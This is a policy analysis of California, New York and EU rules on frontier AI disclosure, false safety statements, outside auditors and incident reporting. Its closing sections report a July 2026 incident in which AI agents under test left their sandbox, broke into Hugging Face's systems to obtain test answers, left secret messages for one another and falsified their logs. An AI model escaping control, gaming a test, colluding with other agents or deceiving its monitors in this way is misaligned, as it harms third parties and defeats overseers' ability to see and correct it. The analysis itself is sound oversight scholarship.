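Developers often use a model themselves for weeks or months before releasing it. SB 53 doesn't count this internal use as deployment, so it requires no transparency report for it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model used internally for AI research could manipulate safety studies, hide weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of later models, if it had harmful aims or someone had tampered with it.

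Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing. New York's default is also three months, but the DFS office must agree to any other schedule.

The phrase "any assessment" leaves a gap, because a company that assessed nothing during a quarter would apparently have nothing to summarise. The company must describe in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and it must follow that framework. Committing there to monthly assessments would therefore close the gap, but committing only to assess the risks "when appropriate" would leave it open.

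Charnock and colleagues also note that SB 53 doesn't specify what a company should disclose about its internal models. They propose four priorities: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones, which safeguards it uses, and what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. The last would be especially useful because it is a number. If a company reported 90% in March and 30% in September, Cal OES would know that experts were reviewing a much smaller share of the changes.

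The public can't read these summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal use, but late amendments made the summaries confidential, according to the committee's analysis. They are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The legislature's reason was that the documents might contain information that could threaten public safety. A journalist can easily check whether a company has published a transparency report, but can't get its summaries through a records request.

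SB 53 also does not ensure that the summaries reach other officials. It requires Cal OES to review incident reports and allows it to forward them to the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but it has no such provisions for the summaries. New York's act expressly allows the DFS office to share summaries with other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general.

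New York's act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts internal-use reports made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one" from public records requests, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Someone requesting one of these reports could argue that the exemption doesn't apply, but a court might well treat the wrong number as an obvious error, especially since the act elsewhere describes the reports as confidential.

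Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can't confirm what a company reports about internal use without access to its models and systems. But they think developers have little incentive to mislead, because SB 53 creates a written record that regulators can use if a safety claim later proves false. That is plausible for published documents, which thousands of people can compare with later events, but less so for a summary that only a few officials will read. They also warn that pressure to disclose could discourage companies from looking closely at their own practices. The words "any assessment" add to this risk, because a company that doesn't look for a problem has nothing to report.

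### When a statement becomes illegal

Both states forbid frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban extends beyond transparency reports, so it could apply to a blog post, an interview or a confidential summary. Only large developers face the acts' civil penalties.

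Because of the ban, the attorney general can ask a court to compare a company's statements with the facts. Otherwise, a company could meet its duty to publish with an untrue report.

The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. California's legislators added this exception late, to meet objections from the bill's opponents. Both conditions must hold, so the exception doesn't cover a statement that the company knew was false or one that a competent developer would have known was false. Neither act specifies whether the company has to prove the exception or the attorney general has to disprove it.

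A securities case suggests how courts may treat the wording of such claims. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a lawsuit by investors against General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise, after a Cruise car hit and dragged a pedestrian. Executives had described the cars as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4 autonomy". In March 2025 a federal court held that investors could not sue over "fully driverless", since reasonable people would take it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. They could sue over "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering standard defines Level 4 and the court could compare the cars with that definition. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether the statements were false.

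The court also compared Cruise's public account of the accident with what Cruise had to tell regulators. An AI company's confidential summaries might be compared with its public statements in the same way, because an exemption from public records requests doesn't by itself keep a document out of a lawsuit. Pao and colleagues, partners at Cooley, advise companies to prefer plain, non-technical language in public, because courts are less likely to test it against a definition. Their advice is sensible for a company that wants to avoid lawsuits, but following it would make safety reports harder to check.

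### A "low" risk and a weak test

Suppose a large developer gives its new model 100 multiple-choice questions about virology. The model answers 61 correctly, and its predecessor answered 60. The developer writes in its transparency report that biological risk from the model is low. The test is weak evidence for that claim because it doesn't show whether the model could help a novice plan an attack, and the multiple-choice format may hide progress, as it did with o3.

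A court would have to decide what the statement means before finding it false. Other statements about the same test would be easier to disprove.

| Statement in the transparency report | What could show that it was false |
|---|---|
| "The model answered 61 of 100 questions correctly" | Test records with a different score |
| "We tested biological risk as our framework requires" | A rule in the framework that the company did not follow |
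| "The model gives novices no significant help beyond public sources" | A trial in which novices with the model did clearly better |
| "Biological risk is low" | A definition of "low", and evidence that the risk was higher |

If the developer's framework defines "low" as giving novices no significant help, the attorney general has a specific claim to test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes what a strong test of that claim must specify: who the novices are, what information they can use without the model, which attacks they try to plan, how experts score the plans and how large an effect counts as material.

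Suppose a laboratory runs such a trial with 120 novices. Half use the model and public sources, and half use public sources alone. Experts judge 24 of the 60 plans in the first group workable (40%), compared with nine of 60 in the second (15%). The difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 40. This would be good evidence that the model gave novices significant help and that the statement was false under the framework's definition.

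If the framework doesn't define "low", the case becomes much harder. The developer could argue that a workable plan on paper is far from a working weapon and that very few people would try to build one. Its experts might estimate a tiny probability of an attack, and the attorney general's experts a larger one. The court would then have to decide, without a legal standard, how much risk still counts as "low".

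The attorney general could argue instead that the statement was misleading because of what the report omitted. If the developer had also run a harder version of the test, found a large improvement and left that result out, readers would have got the wrong impression even though the score of 61 was correct. The omission would also have to be material, which it probably would be if it concerned the main evidence for the company's conclusion.

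The exception depends on what the developer knew at the time. SecureBio published its recommended format for the virology test only after OpenAI had released the o3 report, so it would have been unfair to blame OpenAI for not following it. The fictional developer could make a similar defence if no better test existed when it wrote its report. Its defence would be much weaker if its own biologists had emailed managers to warn that the questions could not support the word "low". An attorney general would therefore need internal messages and test records as well as the published report. A company that sincerely relies on a weak test that its competitors also use will probably not break the ban, even if its model turns out to be dangerous.

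### Redactions and omissions

Developers may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If a company redacted the result of its harder virology test, the attorney general could later compare the two versions and dispute whether the redaction was necessary.

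A large developer may not need to redact anything, however, because it has to publish only summaries of its assessments. Leaving a result out of a summary is not obviously a redaction, so the developer might not have to disclose the omission. The ban on misleading statements still applies, but the state can't act on a missing result until someone learns about it. Even independent reports can have unmarked gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report, which drew on non-public information from four developers, left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

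### "Trust but verify"

Legislators chose disclosure partly because they didn't know enough to write stricter rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts Newsom had convened, proposed an approach based on "trust but verify". It recommended prioritizing public transparency requirements as the best way to advance accountability, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech (2025). The following month, SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, announced in the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill's new disclosure duties built on this approach.

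*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace whose lead writer was Scott Singer, gives the fullest defence of the idea. One of its authors has since joined Cal OES and another Anthropic. The report describes an "evidence dilemma": if legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, society may be unprepared for serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims.

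For example, suppose two years of reports showed that attackers regularly got past one type of safeguard and almost never past another. Legislators could then require the second type with some confidence, whereas in 2025 they would have been guessing.

Critics doubt that summaries can supply this kind of evidence. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles it had selected, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It concluded that catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance, whereas the law provides "disclosure of intent". That phrase slightly understates what the transparency report must contain, since large developers must summarise their results as well as their plans. But the criticism also applies to results that nobody can test. *STREAM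 (ChemBio)* (2025), which introduced the checklist that Reed and colleagues used, found that reports often gave outsiders too little information to confirm the quality of an evaluation.

More detailed reports would help, but a company could fill in every box on a form and still have used the wrong test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common way to present published test results, warns that developers may treat a complete record as proof of a good evaluation.

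The o3 case partly supports both sides. OpenAI had disclosed that it used the single-answer format, a detail SB 53 would not have required, and this helped outside researchers recognise that the score might be misleading. But the report alone could not show that o3 had improved. SecureBio found the improvement by testing both models, which it could do because OpenAI had released them. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model that a company keeps for internal use unless the company gives them access.

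The evidence may also not reach the legislators who would write stricter laws. Cal OES must send the legislature a yearly report on incidents, but SB 53 doesn't require that report to cover the internal-use summaries. New York's yearly report can include anything the DFS office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the office could describe patterns in the summaries without naming companies.

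Checking the claims behind those patterns would require access to test data, models or staff. SB 53 gives Cal OES no express right to demand the data behind a summary. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a provision that would have required independent audits starting in 2030.

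## Outside evaluators and auditors

Under all three laws, developers produce most of the evidence about their own models. Outsiders can check it in two ways. An evaluator tests the model, for example by trying to get it to plan a cyberattack. An auditor examines the company and compares its records with its rules. News coverage often treats the two jobs as one. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), for instance, describes mandatory audits "conducted by AI evaluators". But the jobs require different skills. A biologist who can tell whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work may not know how to trace a release decision through a company's files.

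SecureBio acted as an evaluator when it gave OpenAI's o3 a harder virology test, for which it needed access only to the model. The Midas Project tried to do an auditor's job in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but had only public documents. An auditor with full access could have confirmed which safeguards OpenAI had switched on before the release. That would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed mainly about what the framework meant.

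| Check | What an evaluator can do | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Little that the public can't do | Confirm that the company holds documents it hasn't published |
| Conformity | Show that a model crossed one of the company's own thresholds | Compare records and staff interviews with the framework |
| Accuracy | Repeat a test and compare the score with the published one | Check claims about procedure, such as who approved a release and when |
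| Adequacy | Show that a safeguard fails or that a test missed an ability | Judge the company's procedures against an outside standard, if one exists |

### External evaluation under the Code

Only the EU regime calls for outside testing, which it does through the Code. Under Appendix 3.5 of the text by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. This testing is part of the full risk assessment before release. The evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

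The signatory must give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. Depending on the risk and the type of test, that can include:

- the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning and the numerical signals inside it;
- the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results;
- at least 20 business days for most evaluations;
- enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineers to fix software bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

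How long testers have can greatly affect what they find. Suppose a skilled tester needs 40 hours on average to find a way round a model's cyber safeguards, with the same chance of success in every hour. The probability of finding it within t hours is then 1 - e^(-t/40), which is 33% for two working days (16 hours) and 98% for 20 working days (160 hours). A company's statement that outside experts found no way round its safeguards is therefore weak evidence unless the company also discloses how long they looked.

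A signatory may not store or analyse what evaluators type into the model, or the model's outputs, without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise the signatory could learn the test questions and train its next model to do well on them.

However, much of this list applies only "as appropriate", so signatories have some discretion over how much to show. They have a legitimate reason to be careful, since deeper access makes a model easier to steal. The Code tells signatories to account for that risk and add security measures, which may include background checks on people who can read or alter an unreleased model's weights.

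The Code has two exemptions from outside evaluation. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, and it applies risk by risk. A new model that is much better at hacking but no better at biology would need an outside evaluation for cyber offence, but perhaps not for biological weapons. The company must compare the models' scores on quick tests, know of no difference in design, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. It makes this comparison itself, with no outsider involved. If the older model later loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped. The new model can apparently stay on the market in the meantime.

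The other exemption applies when a signatory can't find a qualified evaluator. The signatory must search early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, it may go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it must consider the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It might, for example, widen its safety margin from 10 percentage points to 15, although the Code doesn't specify how much is enough.

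Developers could abuse the search exemption. The appendix sets no minimum fee and no standard contract, so a developer that offered little money and demanded strict secrecy might find nobody willing to do the work. The AI Office could object that such a developer had never offered adequate resources. It would at least know that no outsider had evaluated the model, because the Model Report must explain why. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help.

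The Code has no similar requirement for auditors. Each signatory assesses at least every 12 months whether it has followed its framework, and it needs independent security reviews only if its internal expertise is inadequate. Outsiders help check whether a signatory's test results are accurate, but the Code leaves checking conformity to the company and the AI Office.

### The choice California and New York leave to developers

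SB 53 and New York's amended act require a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties, and to report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. Neither law requires a developer to use third parties, so a developer could lawfully state in its transparency report that no outside evaluators took part.

A developer that promises outside testing in its framework must keep the promise, but one that promises none can lawfully arrange none.

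Legislators in New York and California considered mandatory audits but dropped them. New York's original RAISE bill would have required large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. Lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill in June 2025, and neither the version Governor Hochul signed that December nor the March 2026 amendment restored it. California's legislators removed audits that SB 53 would have required from 2030.

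An annual audit would have filled a large gap in checking conformity, because an auditor could have read records such as the minutes of the meeting where managers approved a release.

### California's new laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. SB 813 creates a state designation for expert auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a public registry with rules on independence. The laws may also have influence outside California. Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and argue that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

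The final text of SB 813 calls the designated auditors "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). They must have shown expertise in assessing an AI model's risks and in choosing the measurements and methods to do so, so they need many of an evaluator's skills. California's Government Operations Agency must write the designation criteria by 1 January 2028. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, handles conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. A verification organisation may charge those companies market rates, but may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

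The law expressly does not require anyone to hire such an organisation before developing or deploying AI. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The organisations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on matters such as their methods, governance and funding, but they do not have to report what they found at any company.

An earlier version of the bill gave developers a stronger reason to take part. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the developer of a certified model would have had a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care if sued over an injury or property damage. People who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness, but a court would have had to treat the certified developer as careful until the evidence showed otherwise.

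Under the enacted law, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. If a hospital sues a developer after a model shuts down the hospital's computers, the developer can tell the jury about its audit, and the hospital can reply that the auditor never examined the safeguard that failed. The clause refers to the fact that an audit was performed, not to its result. A developer that ignored the audit's findings could still mention the audit in court, though the hospital would then have good reason to ask for the findings.

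Legislators also removed a standard that auditors might have used. According to a California Assembly bill analysis, an earlier version would have covered assessments under an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks of compliance with state law. The enacted text instead requires the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

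From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits covered by AB 1405. The law covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, an audit of whether a developer did so should be covered. A test of what a model can do probably would not be, so evaluators may be able to run such tests without registering.

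The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), includes these rules on independence:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as one.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control or an assessment that it designed for the company.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job at the company while working on its audit.
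- A person who had material responsibility for the audited subject as an employee of the company may not join the audit for 12 months.

Earlier versions would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law apparently has no such waiting period, so an auditor who hopes to work there has a reason not to upset the company's managers.

An auditor must give the company a report on the scope of the audit, the results and the evidence for them, any deficiencies and how to fix them, and whether the company followed its internal safety rules. The auditor must also disclose in the report any material gaps in what it could see, for example if the company refused to hand over its safety team's emails.

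But the law requires the auditor to give this report only to the developer. A developer could commission an audit, learn that it had broken its framework and tell nobody. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years, so a prosecutor might obtain them later, but would first need a reason to request them.

The agency must publish a notice that registering an auditor is not a state endorsement. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of the rules by following their own profession's standards.

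McNerney's office describes SB 813 as the first law of its kind in the country, but *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, counts California as the third state with a recognised auditing framework, after Connecticut and Virginia. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that the California laws were a first step towards audit requirements.

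### The executive order and the proposals that followed

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered a state agency to carry out parts of them sooner. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September 2026, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires. It also brings forward the deadline for opening the auditor registry by 13 months, to 1 December 2027. These deadlines bind the agency, not developers. The order doesn't change the 2029 start date of AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors.

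The order also asked the agency whether several stronger measures would be feasible and effective. One would require every large frontier developer to host a verification organisation on site for periodic audits and evaluations. Another would require independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. A third would require a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organisation would keep testing.

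The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they propose that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The order had instead suggested that the verification organisations decide whether the standards were adequate. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

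Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, promised to move quickly on legislation. "The companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety," he said, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a non-profit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers.

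Newsom announced on 1 December that he would issue another order the following week. According to a 2 December CalMatters story, published by KQED as *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), the order would let agencies start preparing for AI laws he expects will pass in the next few months. Four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 |
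|---|---|
| Designation of verification organisations (SB 813) | Law; criteria not yet due |
| Auditor registry and independence rules (AB 1405) | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 |
| Earlier deadlines (Executive Order N-9-26) | Binding on the state agency |
| Mandatory testing, on-site auditors and emergency shutdown | Proposed |
| Order to prepare for the new bills | Announced, not issued |

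At the federal level, by contrast, top AI company executives met President Trump in late September and endorsed an approach that favours industry self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale.

### How much outside review can achieve

The case for outside review is that a developer has a strong interest in concluding that its own model is safe enough to release. Even honest staff can overlook a weakness in a test they designed, and an outsider may notice it, as SecureBio did with o3. Outside review can also help a careful developer, which otherwise has no convincing way to show that it differs from a careless one that publishes similar claims.

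There may not be enough qualified outside evaluators and auditors. The Code allows for a shortage by exempting developers that search for qualified evaluators and fail to find them. The qualifications it suggests for testing teams include a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. Testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons requires expertise in both biology and AI, and developers want to hire the people who have it. AB 1405's sensible ban on auditing one's own work could shrink the supply further. A firm that helps a developer design its biological tests can't later audit those tests, even if few other firms understand them as well.

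The developer usually chooses and pays the reviewer. California forbids verification organisations to accept fees that depend on the result, but a firm that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat likewise chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment there, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues found that these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

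California could copy these arrangements by assigning verification organisations to developers and paying the organisations from a common fund, but neither SB 813 nor the Code requires either step. Repeating measurements would be harder for AI than for chimney emissions, because a second evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

Restricted access also limits what auditors can learn. AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose gaps in the evidence but gives them no right to demand the missing material. Placing auditors inside companies, as Newsom's order suggested, would make it harder to hide problems from them. It could also make them less independent, since auditors who work alongside a safety team for years may adopt its assumptions.

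The hardest problem is the lack of an agreed standard. An accountant can check a company's books against accounting rules that the company did not write, but an AI auditor has mostly the developer's own framework to check against. If that framework is lax, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance, and readers might wrongly take the report as evidence that the model is safe.

BSA, a software industry group, warned that SB 813 risked "prematurely privileging particular methodologies" and argued that legislators should first establish where independent verification is necessary. The danger is real, since auditors might have accepted a result that hid o3's improvement if a state had endorsed the single-answer virology test in early 2025. But while the state waits for better methods, auditors have to rely on standards that companies choose, and companies have a commercial reason to choose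 lenient ones.

This objection is much weaker against conformity audits. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework without deciding whether the framework is strict enough, because the company has already written the rules and its records show what it did. New York could have required such audits in 2025 without waiting for scientists to agree on how to measure catastrophic risk.

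## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face breach

Auditors and evaluators mostly see what a developer lets them see. An incident, such as a model breaking into another company's computers, provides evidence that the developer didn't plan to produce and may be unable to hide. It can show that a risk assessment was wrong even if the developer followed its framework and reported its test scores honestly. All three laws require developers to report the worst incidents, but they differ on how bad an incident must be before it has to be reported.

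Suppose a developer estimates that its models will escape from a test environment once in 100,000 runs, while an outside expert estimates once in 1,000. Over 2,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is about 2% if the developer is right and 86% if the expert is right. An official might start out believing that the developer's estimate is ten times as likely to be right as the expert's. After hearing of an escape, the official should think the expert's estimate is about four times as likely to be right as the developer's, but will go on trusting the developer if the news never reaches them.

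The number of runs matters too. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber tests and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had reached a real organisation's systems, according to the news article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026). Six such runs in 600 would have been far more alarming, but SB 53's prescribed incident report form has no field for the total number of runs.

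### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident", which all three define identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
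- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

Stolen weights or loss of control would be reportable if they caused even a minor injury, such as a broken finger. A catastrophic risk has materialised only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that a developer may have to report before anyone is harmed.

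Under SB 53's definition, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. The developer would also not have to report that a model had escaped its control and destroyed $900 million worth of property, unless the model had deceived it in the process.

The EU's threshold is much lower, because one death is enough and the model need only have contributed to it indirectly. As quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined,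 which businesses have criticised. The definition also refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, so it fits awkwardly with duties that apply to the models inside them.

| Event | California and New York | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights, and nobody comes to harm | Not reportable | Reportable under the Code as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| A chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, and the patient dies | Not reportable, unless it involved loss of control or stolen weights | Reportable |
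| A model falsifies its own activity records, and nobody comes to harm | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No clear duty |

The state laws may require more than the EU does in the case of the falsified records. The EU defines an incident by the harm it causes, so its definition can exclude alarming model behavior that hasn't yet damaged anything.

### When reports are due

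| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| The Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
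| The Code | Death | 10 days |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under SB 53, the 24-hour warning goes to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police. Other reports go to Cal OES. The Code's reporting periods start when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

SB 53 requires a developer to report only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it later learns more, but doesn't have to. A report under the Code covers the chain of events, the harm, the developer's response and an analysis of the cause. The signatory must update it at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving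 it.

All these deadlines depend on the developer noticing the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly may have longer to report than one that monitors them well. The Code partly addresses this by having signatories look for incidents in sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so a victim could alert the state before the developer did. But Cal OES can choose whether to review the public's reports, while it must review those from developers.

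### The breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. As Arnold and Llerena describe it, researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a test environment without internet access. The models left that environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to obtain the answers to the test. Apparently nobody had told them to do this.

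Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the attack was so sophisticated, the German broadcaster DW reported. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the systems that run its live service. The attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

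OpenAI then let METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, investigate. According to a summary of their late August report by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, agents working for OpenAI had left secret messages for one another on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't settle whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

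### Was the breach reportable in California?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. This is easy to confirm from the published facts for three of the four kinds of incident the law covers.

| Kind of incident | Published facts | Does the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, with injury | No reported injury | No |
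| Materialised catastrophic risk | No reported deaths, and no sign of damage near $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control, with injury | The models left their test environment, but there was no reported injury | No |
| Deception that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Secret messages and falsified logs | Disputed |

The breach was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, and it falls outside that part of the definition only because nobody was hurt.

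It is harder to tell whether the incident fits the deception category. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but noted that the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The models might simply have used every means available to solve the task. METR and Redwood's findings make deception much more plausible, because an agent that falsifies its own log misleads anyone who uses that log to monitor it. These findings came out about two weeks after Snow spoke.

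SB 53 excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so OpenAI could not rely on the exclusion just because all this happened during an evaluation. The test measured the models' ability to attack computer systems. Arnold and Llerena knew of no sign that OpenAI had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company, and there is no sign that it was meant to make agents falsify their logs.

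Arnold and Llerena regard the final condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, as the hardest to meet. The breach did limited financial damage and injured nobody, and it would take many further steps to reach a disaster that injures more than 50 people. They also point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential consequences of its actions, so greater ability alone can't be enough to meet the condition.

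There is also a reasonable argument that the breach was reportable. SB 53's test is what the deception demonstrates about future risk, and an event can demonstrate a great deal about that without doing much damage. The definition of catastrophic risk lists autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control among the kinds of conduct that can lead to disaster, and these models did both. If OpenAI had thought such behaviour very unlikely, the breach should have raised its estimate of the risk. But the law doesn't specify what the increase should be measured against. A developer that had already rated the risk as high could say that the breach taught it little, so it might have less to report than one that had rated the risk as low.

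Cal OES has not published a detailed analysis of these conditions. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident wasn't reportable. Snow's conclusion was reasonable given what the public knew in early August, but it is less well supported now.

The law also requires the developer to decide too much before it reports. To know whether an incident is reportable, OpenAI would need to establish whether its models had used deception, for what purpose, and what this implied about catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to help governments answer such questions. In this case, the public learned what it knows of the answers because OpenAI chose to disclose the breach and let investigators in.

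### What OpenAI reported to the EU

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It is less clear whether the company had to.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models before they go on the market. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, argues that the breach therefore probably falls outside the reporting duty (Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*). OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, replies that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI had reporting duties for it. GPT-5.6 launched only in July, the month of the breach, so this argument depends on whether the release came before the breach.

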